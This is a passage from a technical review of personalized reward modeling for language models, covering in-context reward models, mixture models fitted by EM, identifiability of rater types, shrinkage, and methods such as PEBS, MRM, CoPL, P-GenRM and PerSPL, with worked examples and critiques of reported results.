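In-context reward models take the rater's past comparisons and the new pair as input and predict the choice, without a separate encoder or latent variable. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares these models with ones that take a written summary of the comparisons as input or have some parameters trained for each user. Without a latent variable, an in-context model has no prior to collapse to, but it can still learn to ignore the comparisons.

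*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* analyzes a simplified transformer with one layer. Let d_i be the difference between the two responses' features in the rater's i-th comparison, and let c_i be +1 if the rater chose the second response and −1 otherwise. For a new pair with feature difference d, the model predicts

P(second preferred) = sigmoid(a · U d), where a = (1/N) Σ c_i d_i.

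The vector a is the average of the feature differences, each pointing toward the response the rater chose. It summarizes the rater much as z does, but without a variance. The matrix U is learned in training and is the same for every rater.

The paper proves that this model can mispredict some new raters even with unlimited comparisons. For example, if two responses differ in only one feature, always by +1 or −1, and the rater's true weight on it is θ, then the rater's summary a approaches tanh(θ/2) as comparisons accumulate. This limit is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4, so a rater with four times the weight has a summary only about twice as large. If U is right for the rater with θ = 1, the model predicts that the rater with θ = 4 will prefer the response with the higher feature value 89% of the time, instead of the correct 98%. With several features, the distortion can change which response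 the model ranks first.

The paper's proof covers only a model that applies one fixed linear map to an average, so it doesn't support the broader conclusion that binary choices contain too little information to adapt to new raters. Logistic regression can recover θ from the same choices if there are enough of them and the features vary sufficiently.

The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time equals twice the score gap, which removes the distortion. In a simulation with GPT-2 as the in-context model, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on raters from a new population, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on raters like those in training.

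The paper also tested GPT-2 on choices from 42 people, who made 60 to 200 each. Every option was a pair of foods, one of which the participant would receive at random. The table shows accuracy on participants held out of training.

| Input | 4 past choices | 8 past choices | 16 past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Choices and response times | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

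Accuracy rose with the number of past choices, so the model was using them. But each option's features came from the participant's own earlier ratings of the foods, which already contain much of that person's individual taste. The paper also reports no results for a pooled model trained on the same features, so the gain from personalization is unknown.

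## When can a mixture model find types of rater?

Most of the models so far let every rater have their own preferences. A mixture model assumes there are only K types of rater. Type k has its own reward r_k and makes up a share π_k of the population. The data don't include each rater's type, so the model has to learn the raters' types and the rewards together.

### Expectation–maximization

The standard method is expectation–maximization (EM), which starts from a guess at the rewards and shares and then alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the probability that rater j belongs to type k:

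τ_jk = π_k L_jk / Σ_m π_m L_jm.

Here L_jk is the likelihood of rater j's choices under type k's reward, calculated by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of those choices. The maximization step refits each type's reward, weighting each observation by its probability of belonging to that type, as the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes. If the model assigns whole raters to types, all of rater j's comparisons get the weight τ_jk in type k's loss. The new share π_k is the average of τ_jk over the raters. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

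Suppose type A picks the concise answer 80% of the time, type B picks it 30% of the time, and the types are equally common. If a rater picks it in three of four comparisons, those choices have a likelihood of 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 under type A and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 under type B. The probability that this rater is type A is 0.102 / (0.102 + 0.019) = 0.84. It would be 0.98 if the rater had picked the concise answer all four times, 0.37 if twice and 0.06 if once.

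Suppose three raters pick the concise answer four, three and one times out of four. In the maximization step, type A's new rate is the share of concise picks, with each rater weighted by their probability of being type A, which gives (0.98 × 4 + 0.84 × 3 + 0.06 × 1) / (4 × 1.88) = 86%. Type B's new rate is 33%, and type A's share of raters rises from 50% to 63%.

A few labels per rater are useful if the types differ this much. With the true rates and shares, the mixture model would predict a rater's fifth choice from the first four correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for a pooled model and 75% for a model given the rater's type.

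### Hard assignment and assignment per comparison

Hard assignment puts each rater entirely in the most likely type. It is simpler, since each reward model trains only on its own raters' data, but it exaggerates the differences between types. In the example, a type B rater who happens to pick the concise answer three times counts fully as type A. With unlimited raters who give four labels each, hard assignment settles at estimates of 87% and 29%, even when it starts from the true rates of 80% and 30%. Collecting more labels from each rater corrects this error, but adding raters does not.

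A model can also assign each comparison, rather than each rater, to a type. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) does this, with prior weights that depend on the prompt. In the example, every concise pick would count 73% toward type A and every detailed pick 22%, regardless of who made it. Such a model could learn that programming questions need a different reward from requests for poems. But it treats one rater's four choices as if they came from four different raters, so it cannot learn that a person tends to choose consistently.

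### Why a model needs repeated labels from one rater

If each rater in the example gives one label, the concise answer gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% of the labels, the same as for a single type that picks it 55% of the time. With two labels per rater, the chance that a rater picks the concise answer twice is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 36.5% for the mixture and 0.55² = 30.25% for the single type.

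The difference of 0.0625 is the covariance between two choices by the same rater, and it equals the variance of the raters' individual rates. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. If we assume nothing about the form of people's preferences, anonymous labels determine only the average preference for each pair. Repeated labels from the same rater also determine how much of the disagreement is persistent.

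Two labels per rater can show that raters differ, but not what the types are. In a second possible population, 82% of raters pick the concise answer 66.7% of the time and 18% pick it 1.6% of the time. The concise answer again gets 55% of the votes, and again 36.5% of raters pick it twice. A third label separates the two populations, since 27.0% of raters would pick the concise answer three times in the first and 24.3% in the second. In general, K types have K rates and K − 1 free shares, so identifying them from one kind of pair takes at least 2K − 1 labels per rater.

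### What the Bradley–Terry formula adds

Anonymous labels can reveal more if each type follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose that doubling the difference in length between the two answers also doubles each type's score gap. Type A then picks the concise answer 94.1% of the time and type B 15.5%, for an average of 54.8%. A single type that started at 55% would move to 59.9%. The vote shares can therefore distinguish the mixture from a single type, even with one label per rater.

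Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, settled when such traces are enough to identify two types. With n responses, each type has n − 1 free score differences, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns, including the share of raters who belong to the first type. Each pair of responses gives one vote share, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. Four responses give six vote shares, too few for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine.

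Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used computer algebra to check one case with five responses. It had only one solution, apart from swapping the names of the two types. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to all cases except a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn scores would almost never be an exception.

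The result assumes that the researcher knows every vote share exactly. It doesn't establish how many comparisons would be enough in practice, and it doesn't cover more than two types. Datasets for reward models rarely contain five responses to the same prompt with votes on every pair, so a reward model would have to rely on features that recur across prompts. If real choices depart from the formula, for instance because some raters click at random, the fitted model could wrongly represent the departure as a second type.

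Types are easier to identify when raters compare more than two responses at a time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that combines EM with direct preference optimization. They argue that comparing two responses can be too little to separate types, and suggest comparing three. This advice fits results by Zhang and colleagues, who found that four responses are enough to identify two types if raters pick the best of three. Four are also enough if raters rank all of them, because a ranking contains several choices by the same person.

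### Learning the average reward

Even someone who wants a single reward for everybody may need to know how raters differ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when raters belong to different types, anonymous comparisons do not determine how responses rank by average reward. This holds for any continuous choice formula, including Bradley–Terry. The result is consistent with the theorem on five responses, which assumes exactly two types and allows for exceptions.

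The concise answer gets 55% of the votes in both populations above, but its average score gap differs. In the first, the gaps are +1.39 for type A and −0.85 for type B, so the concise answer leads by 0.27 on average. In the second, it trails by 0.17 on average because the minority dislikes it so strongly.

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction that uses two labels from each person. If h is the average score gap and V is its variance across raters, the vote share is approximately

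sigmoid(h) + ½ sigmoid″(h) V.

They prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot recover V from anonymous data. With pairs of labels from the same rater, they estimate V as (J − p²) / sigmoid′(h)², where p is the chance that a random rater picks the response once and J is the chance that the same rater picks it twice. They train a model to predict J, so the two labels can be about different prompts. In the first population, the correction raises the estimated gap from 0.20 to the correct value, 0.27. It also gives 0.27 for the second population, where the true gap is −0.17, because p and J are the same in both. The correction helps when tastes are spread fairly evenly around the average, but it can fail when a small group feels strongly.

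If every type labels every pair, the average score gap can be learned exactly from the pairs on which all the types agree. In the first population, a type A rater and a type B rater both pick the concise answer 24% of the time and both pick the detailed one 14% of the time. The logarithm of 0.24/0.14 is 0.54, which is the sum of the two types' score gaps, so the average is 0.27. This method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons must also discard those pairs. They suggest instead fitting a reward for each type and averaging the rewards, but that again requires finding the types.

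They tested the unanimous labels on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length texts respectively. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a pooled model.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) make no assumption about types. They ask how many times each person must compare the same two chatbots on the same task before the average ranking can be learned. The number of repeats needed grows as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between two chatbots, and no method can do better. A natural method that estimates each person's score gap and averages the estimates needs about 1/Δ² repeats, because limiting the estimates to the permitted range biases them.

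Such repeats are scarce. Aiyer and Shao point out that the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. Their theory also treats repeated answers as independent, but a person who sees the same pair again may remember the first answer. A mixture model doesn't need literal repeats, because it assumes that types of rater exist and uses each type's reward to link a rater's choices on different pairs.

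*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) avoids estimating the mixture, which it describes as often unidentifiable. The method trains the reward model to match the majority's choice on each pair, however large the majority is. This recovers the average ranking if tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average. With simulated personas whose tastes were not forced to be symmetric, the method reduced disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8%. It would still choose the wrong response in the second population above, which is far from symmetric.

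### Experiments with reward models

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought mixtures of reward models to wide attention with *MaxMin-RLHF*. They call their algorithm EM, but it assigns each rater wholly to one type and ignores how common each type is. They simulated raters with GPT-4, using prompts that described different preferences, and combined two groups of 30 into a training set of 60. The base model was Tulu2-7B, an open language model. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had sorted every rater correctly on all three datasets. Their method then trains a chatbot for the worst-off type.

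This was an easy test. The researchers told the algorithm that there were two types, the groups were equal in size, and the instructions to GPT-4 made them distinct. They did vary the size of the groups, but only for the pooled reward model:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
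| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The pooled model's accuracy for the minority fell below chance when the majority was only twice as large. These figures are a good reason to separate the groups, but they don't show that the mixture can find a group that makes up a tenth of the raters.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also from 2024, tested hard assignment on human raters. It took the five Reddit TL;DR labelers with the most comparisons, used 5,373 from each, and sorted the labelers into two clusters. With Llama-3-8B, the clustered reward model was significantly more accurate than the pooled one when training could also change the upper layers of the language model. When only the output layer was trainable, performance was worse. Separating these five people could therefore improve accuracy, but five people can form two groups in only 15 ways, and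 finding a good grouping doesn't establish that labelers in general come in two types. The test also relied on thousands of labels per rater, which few raters in any public dataset have given.

In a small follow-up with less data per person, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 Reddit TL;DR labelers into two groups by their learned embeddings. The pooled model was right on 52.1% of comparisons, and the two groups' models on 53.2% and 52.7%. All three accuracies are barely above chance and well below the rate at which two labelers agree. It is also unclear whether the models were tested on the same comparisons, so the differences are not evidence of types of rater.

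### How many types?

The 2024 paper on clustering also gives a bound that shows the tradeoff in choosing K. One term grows roughly in proportion to K divided by the number of comparisons per rater, since more types mean more rewards to estimate and more ways to assign a rater to the wrong one. Another term measures how much the raters within a cluster differ, and it falls as K rises. The bound can't be used to choose K on real data because it depends on unknown constants and on the raters' true differences.

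A practical way to choose the number of types, K, is to hold out some of each rater's comparisons, assign the rater to a type using the rest, and pick the K that best predicts the held-out comparisons. Training likelihood can't be used to choose K, because adding a type never makes the best fit worse. A model may also need more types in training than there are distinct tastes among the raters, as the simulated P-RLHF test suggested.

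The K that predicts best isn't necessarily the number of real types. The table shows how often raters would pick the concise answer in four comparisons under three descriptions of the population. In the last row, raters' rates vary smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the two-type mixture.

| Concise picks out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
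| One type (55%) | 4.1% | 20.0% | 36.8% | 29.9% | 9.2% |
| Two types (80% and 30%) | 12.1% | 21.9% | 20.9% | 24.3% | 20.9% |
| Smooth variation | 12.9% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 20.7% |

The first row is easy to rule out, but reliably telling the second from the third would take well over a thousand raters. A mixture may therefore predict well simply because two types roughly approximate a continuous range of tastes.

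### Local optima and small types

EM can get stuck. If all types start with the same reward, they fit every rater equally well, so they all get the same update and the model stays pooled. Random starting points avoid this, but different ones can lead to different types. For example, if raters' tastes for brevity and warmth vary independently, two types can split the raters by either taste. Hard assignment may keep whichever split it finds first, even if the other predicts more choices correctly.

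The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* describes a method by Nguyen and Zhang (2023) that clusters the data first to get a better starting point. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) replaces EM with a method that groups users first and then fits one Bradley–Terry model to each group. This method compared favorably with EM in the paper's tests.

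Rare types are harder to find. Suppose type B makes up 5% of raters instead of half, and each rater gives four labels. A rater who picks the concise answer once is then more likely to be type A (54%) than type B, even though this pattern is typical of type B. Hard assignment that accounts for the types' shares would place about three quarters of type B raters in type A.

Ignoring the shares, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, produces the opposite error. Nearly all type B raters end up in the right group, but type A raters who land there by chance make up 79% of it. Refitting on this group raises type B's estimated rate from 30% to 42%. But with 20 labels per rater, 84% of the group would be type B.

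Some algorithms rule out small types. Koo and colleagues guide their latent variable with balanced k-means, which divides users into groups of equal size. That suited their simulation, where the two kinds of user were equally common. If one kind made up only a tenth of the users, most of the users in its group would be of the other kind.

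## What can be done for raters with few labels?

A mixture model can identify a rater's type from a few labels because there are only a few types. A few labels are much less informative if every rater has their own preferences. Suppose a rater picks concise responses over detailed ones 90% of the time, and a model estimates this rater's weight on conciseness from five comparisons. The rater has a 59% chance of picking the concise response all five times. If that happens, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the best-fitting weight is infinite and the model predicts that this rater will never choose a detailed response.

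Adapting a reward model to a rater can make its predictions less accurate, even with more labels. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) gave several reward models 50 examples from each of five simulated users. Two of the models, which combine several specialized networks, predicted the users' choices less accurately after adapting than before. The remedies all use information beyond the rater's own labels.

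### Shrinkage

Let θ be some quantity that differs between raters, such as the weight on conciseness. Across raters it has mean μ and variance τ². An estimate from one rater's own labels is right on average but has sampling variance V. Shrinkage mixes this estimate with the population mean:

shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × μ.

The expected squared error is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ².

The first term comes from noise in the rater's labels, and the second from ignoring part of what makes the rater different. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives the best weight,

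ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

If τ² = 1 and a single label has a variance of 10, then n labels give V = 10/n.

| Labels | Error of separate fit | Error of population mean | Weight ω | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

When a rater has fewer than ten labels, fitting a separate model to that rater is worse than treating the rater as average. Shrinkage beats both in every row, but by fifty labels it is only slightly better than the separate model.

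The formula requires τ², which can't be observed directly. Separate estimates vary between raters both because the raters differ and because of sampling noise, so subtracting the average V from the variance of the estimates gives an estimate of τ². If every rater gave five labels and the separate estimates have a variance of 3, sampling noise accounts for 2 and the estimate of τ² is 1. If the result is negative, τ² is set to zero and every rater gets the population mean. This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data.

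The penalties on raters' vectors or weights in AART, PReF and RBD have a similar effect. For numeric ratings with Gaussian noise, adding (θ − μ)²/(2τ²) to the loss gives exactly the weight ω. There is no such simple formula for comparisons, but the penalty still matters less as a rater gives more labels, and it keeps the weight in the five-comparison example finite. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) extends the idea to rankings by pulling each person's ordering of items toward a central one.

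### Calibrating people's ratings

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to the human ratings in PRISM. Some people use the whole 100-point scale and others only part of it, and some are more generous than others. Raj first trained a pooled reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and then described each rater by a straight line:

rating = α_j × reward + β_j + noise.

PEBS fits a line to each rater's ratings as a function of reward, then shrinks the slope and offset toward their population means. The slope α_j is the number of rating points that rater j adds per point of reward, and the offset β_j measures the rater's generosity. The reward model doesn't change.

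The test covered 1,394 raters with between 6 and 144 ratings each. The table shows the root-mean-square error on held-out ratings.

| Calibration | Error in rating points | Change from shared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | +6.3% |
| One line shared by all raters | 25.5 | – |
| A separate line per rater | 23.7 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 | −8.6% |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a line for each rater. Shrinkage added less than half a rating point, although it beat the separate fit for 77% of raters. With Raj's variance estimates, a rater with six ratings gets a weight of 0.56 on their own offset, and one with 144 gets 0.97, so shrinkage barely changes many of the offsets.

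The offsets also matter far more than the slopes. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for shrinking only the slopes. Offsets helped even when Raj scrambled the rewards, because a rater's generosity helps predict their ratings whatever the responses contain. The gain was smaller, at 5.9%, when the test ratings came from a conversation not used for calibration.

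When Raj varied the number of ratings per person, fitting a separate line for each person took 20 ratings to match the shared line, while shrinkage beat the shared line with five or more. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the shared line. Shrinkage with the correct variances could not have done worse on average, so the estimated variances were probably wrong. Even in the main test, 28% of raters had larger errors with shrinkage than with the shared line. A rater with unusual habits and few ratings is especially at risk, because shrinkage treats the unusual ratings mostly as noise.

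None of this changes which response the model ranks first. The offset cancels in a comparison, as AART's rater vectors do, and a positive slope only stretches or shrinks the gap. If responses A and B have rewards of 1.2 and 0.7, a rater with slope 10 and offset 60 gets predicted ratings of 72 and 67, while one with slope 4 and offset 30 gets 34.8 and 32.8. Response A wins both times. Pairwise accuracy on PRISM was accordingly 68.3% with and without the personal lines. (One rater had a slightly negative slope, but this made no difference to the measured accuracy.)

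The slope affects how confident a prediction is, and the Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%. Raj attributes this drop to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in a comparison, so unusual slopes are a more likely source.

The method worked on some other datasets but not all. It reduced the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful texts were. On MultiPref, whose raters used a five-point scale, the gain was only 0.5%. A formula that was almost exactly right about the gain on PRISM had predicted 18%. Raj explains that five-point ratings violate the formula's Gaussian assumptions.

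Raj also tested calibration without individual raters, by training models to predict the coherence scores in HelpSteer2 and treating the dataset's five quality scores as five raters. Calibration reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. It may have failed with the last two because they gave nearly all responses similar scores. The failures probably have more to do with those reward models than with calibrating to real people, since PEBS improved predictions on PRISM with all three reward models that Raj tried, including one built on Llama-3.2-3B.

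### Learning where to start

To change the ranking of responses, a method has to adapt a rater's weights on several rewards. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, introduced Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which learns starting weights from which a single training step suits a new rater. Its reward is a weighted sum of two shared rewards. Training splits each seen rater's comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%), and runs two nested loops:

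1. The inner loop starts from the shared weights w₀ and takes one gradient step on rater i's support set, w_i = w₀ − a∇L_i(w₀), where a is the step size.
2. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights w_i on the rater's query set. It then changes w₀ and the shared rewards to lower that loss, taking into account how they affect the inner step.

Suppose there is one shared reward, the rater's weight starts at w₀ = 0, and the step size is 1. In the rater's only support comparison, the shared reward scores the chosen response one point higher. The gradient is −0.5, so one step raises the weight to 0.5 and the predicted chance of the same choice from 50% to 62%. If the outer loop doubles the shared reward, the lead is two points, the weight becomes 1, and the chance rises to 88%. Training the shared rewards therefore also sets how far one comparison moves a prediction. The more consistently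 raters choose, the larger the moves that lower the query loss, so the outer loop learns something similar to the weight ω.

Cai and colleagues ran both loops with Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients. If Adam starts afresh for each rater, its first step moves every weight up or down by the same fixed amount, so two weights have only four possible outcomes after that step. More labels would make a rater more likely to get the best of the four, but would not allow finer distinctions between raters.

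The outer loop also gives more weight to raters whose loss stays high after adaptation. Each rater's query loss L_i is multiplied by

sigmoid((L_i − c) / 0.5),

where c is set so that about half the raters in a training batch are above it. If c is 0.6, a rater with a loss of 1.1 gets a weight of 0.73 and one with a loss of 0.3 gets 0.35. A high loss can mean that a rater has unusual tastes or that the rater chooses inconsistently, and the formula can't distinguish the two. That may be why concentrating on the hardest tenth of raters instead of the hardest half lowered overall accuracy without helping the hardest raters.

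The ablation used PRISM's human raters. The table shows pairwise accuracy for unseen raters, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Version | All unseen raters | Worst 10% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% | 53.2% |
| Weights trained separately for each rater | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.4% |
| No extra weight for hard raters | 64.5% | 37.2% | 52.7% |
| One network instead of shared rewards | 63.8% | 37.2% | 52.5% |

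The learned starting point improved accuracy the most, by 1.8 points. The extra weight for hard raters added 0.4 points, about as much as accuracy varied between splits. Using more than two shared rewards brought no noticeable gain.

Much of the shortfall for the worst 10% of raters may be luck. A typical PRISM rater has 19 comparisons, and half of them, about ten, are used for testing. If a model were right 65% of the time for every rater, the unluckiest tenth of raters would still average only about 37% on ten comparisons.

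### Borrowing from similar raters

A single starting point treats all new raters alike until they have given labels. Another approach looks for raters in the training data who made similar choices. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph that links each rater to the responses they chose and, with a different kind of link, to those they rejected. A neural network repeatedly updates each rater's vector from the vectors of the linked responses, and each response's vector from those of the linked raters. Two raters who never judged the same response can therefore affect each other's vectors if a chain of other raters and responses connects them. The final rater vector determines which of eight small adapters is used in a language-model reward model, alongside an adapter shared by all raters.

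For a new rater, CoPL finds the seen raters who liked at least one of the same responses. It then calculates how well each one's predicted preferences fit the new rater's choices,

γ_u = Σ log sigmoid(s_u(chosen) − s_u(rejected)),

where s_u is the graph's score for seen rater u. A softmax turns these values into weights, and the new rater's vector is the weighted average of the seen raters' vectors. Suppose one neighbor's scores give each of the new rater's choices a probability of 80%, and another's give each a probability of 60%. After two choices, the first neighbor gets a weight of 64%, and after eight, 91% (with the softmax temperature set to 1). This is the same calculation as the expectation step of a mixture model in which every neighbor is an equally common type.

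Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated raters based on UltraFeedback-P. Each rater had 8 labels when there were two types of rater and 16 when there were four. They measured accuracy on 100 unseen raters with the small language model Gemma-2B.

| Model | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| CoPL | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| A separate model for each true type | 64.7% | 61.3% |

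With four types, fitting the new rater's vector directly to the 16 labels gave 59.2% accuracy, and an unweighted average of the neighbors gave 59.9%, so choosing the right neighbors helped. The graph was also essential, since replacing its vectors with ordinary annotator embeddings cut accuracy for seen raters from 62.6% to 56.8%, close to the pooled model's 56.2%.

These conditions suit the method unusually well. Every new rater had about 2,500 seen raters with exactly the same taste, and all of them labeled pairs from one set of about 26,000. In PRISM, where no two raters judged the same item, the graph would split into unconnected pieces and a new rater would have no neighbors. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) relaxes the need for raters to label the same pairs, in the setting of people's choices between interface designs. It also describes a new user by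 weights on earlier users, but it predicts a choice from the earlier users' labels on identical or similar pairs. It selects the new user's first questions to reveal which earlier users they most resemble.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds similar raters by comparing written descriptions of their preferences. Its reward model is a language model that reads a few of a rater's past choices, describes the rater's preferences, writes scoring criteria for the current prompt, and then scores each response. Another model turns the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 50 groups, each with a prototype. Further training refines the prototypes. For a new rater, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype and selects the most similar raters in its group. It then scores each response several times using the new rater's history and several times using the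 similar raters' histories.

The method was tested on human choices from 131 users of Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and 720 PRISM participants. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was as follows:

| Scorings from own history | Scorings from similar raters | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 4 | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
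| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The standard errors are about 1.4 to 1.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 to 0.9 on PRISM, so adding data from similar raters helped a little at most. Using 32 scorings from the rater's own history did about as well as the best combination. Data from similar raters alone was a poor substitute for that history, and on PRISM it did more than five points worse than a pooled reward model (63.3%).

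The number of past choices made a much larger difference. On Chatbot Arena, without the extra scorings, accuracy was 59.8% with one past comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The number of prototypes mattered less:

| Prototypes | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 72.7% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| PRISM | 65.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

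Comparing against the first column overstates the benefit of prototypes, because that column gives the result with a single scoring, while the others use eight scorings from the rater's own history and four from similar raters. Using 50 prototypes added 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.7 on PRISM over a baseline with eight of the rater's own scorings and no prototypes.

Zhang and colleagues also report a test with three past interactions per user on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from online forums. The reward models ranked six language models by the quality of their answers, and three AI judges supplied the correct ranking. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger language model. With only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in one of the three question categories would produce this gap, so the test provides little evidence about new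 human raters.

### Adding unlabeled responses

A language model can write any number of responses, and *PerSPL* uses them to create extra labels for each rater. It first trains a reward model with LoRe's architecture on the labeled comparisons. For each rater, it then fits a rising curve that converts a response's score into the probability that the response is one the rater would choose. It applies each curve to a large shared pool of unlabeled responses and keeps the confident guesses as labels. It then retrains the model from scratch on both kinds of label and repeats the cycle.

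This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not provide. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both comparisons are correct, but the rejected response on the first prompt scores far above the chosen one on the second, so no single threshold separates good responses from bad ones. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty,

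((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)²,

which pulls the midpoint of each pair toward zero. If both midpoints were exactly zero, the scores would be 0.5 and −0.5 on each prompt.

The ablation on Reddit TL;DR's human labelers used 20 seen raters with 150 labels each and 20 unseen raters with 50 each.

| Training | Seen raters | Unseen raters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Labels and centering | 69.1% | 70.3% |
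| Labels and unlabeled responses, no centering | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All three | 70.9% | 70.3% |

So far, the method has helped least where labels are scarcest. Without centering, the unlabeled responses made results much worse. With centering, they added 1.8 points for seen raters but nothing for unseen ones. With 100 labels per seen rater, they added 1.3 points for seen raters and 0.6 for unseen ones.

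On Chatbot Arena, with 12 labels from each of 19 unseen people, PerSPL scored 81.0% and LoRe 78.4%. The paper reports no ablation on these data, and the scores varied by more than two points between runs.

Unlabeled responses also helped more when they came from the same language models as the labeled ones, in a test with simulated raters and 20% of labels flipped. They added 3.2 points in that case and 0.7 points when they all came from other models. The model's guesses add no new information about a rater's taste, because it derives them from the labels it already has. If its guesses about a rater are wrong, it trains on those errors.

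### Assumptions and costs

| Method | What it needs from a new rater | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBS | At least five numeric ratings | Raters differ in how they use the scale | Almost none |
| Meta Reward Modeling | A few comparisons | A few shared rewards cover everyone's tastes | Nested training loops |
| CoPL | Comparisons that overlap with other raters' | Some seen rater has similar tastes | Training the graph and storing every rater's vector |
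| P-GenRM | About three comparisons | A language model can infer tastes from a few choices | Up to 24 written evaluations per prediction |
| PerSPL | Some comparisons (12 or 50 in the human tests) | The model's confident guesses are mostly right | A large response pool and repeated training |

P-GenRM's extra evaluations can run in parallel, so scoring time grows much more slowly than the number of evaluations. On eight high-end graphics processors, scoring the Chatbot Arena test set took 14 minutes with one evaluation and 23 minutes with 24.

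The methods also differ in what happens when a rater gives more labels. In PEBS, the weight on the rater's own estimate approaches 1. CoPL weights the best-fitting neighbors more heavily, but its vector is still an average of other raters' vectors, so a rater whose taste no seen rater shares may never get a good vector. Whenever P-GenRM uses similar raters, it gives them half the total weight, however many choices the rater has made. In the Reddit TL;DR experiments, PerSPL likewise gave guessed labels 30% of the weight in its training loss, however many real labels there were.

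PEBS handles the shift from few labels to many most cleanly, but it can't change which response scores higher. Shrinking a rater's weights on several shared rewards, as RBD's penalty does, can change this.

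## How should predictions of individual raters be tested?

A model with rater-specific parts can score well without having learned anything about individual raters. It may have memorized the test responses during training, or learned only what nearly everyone in the dataset likes. A sound test must rule out both. It also needs an estimate of the noise ceiling, because 70% accuracy is excellent if the ceiling is 72% but poor if it is 95%.

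### What to hold out

Testing on a random fifth of each rater's comparisons is unreliable when one prompt yields several comparisons. In Community Alignment, each choice among four responses gives three pairs with the same winner. If each pair has an 80% chance of being in the training set, 96% of test pairs have at least one of the other two pairs from the same choice in the training set. The model can then predict these test pairs correctly by memorizing which response won.

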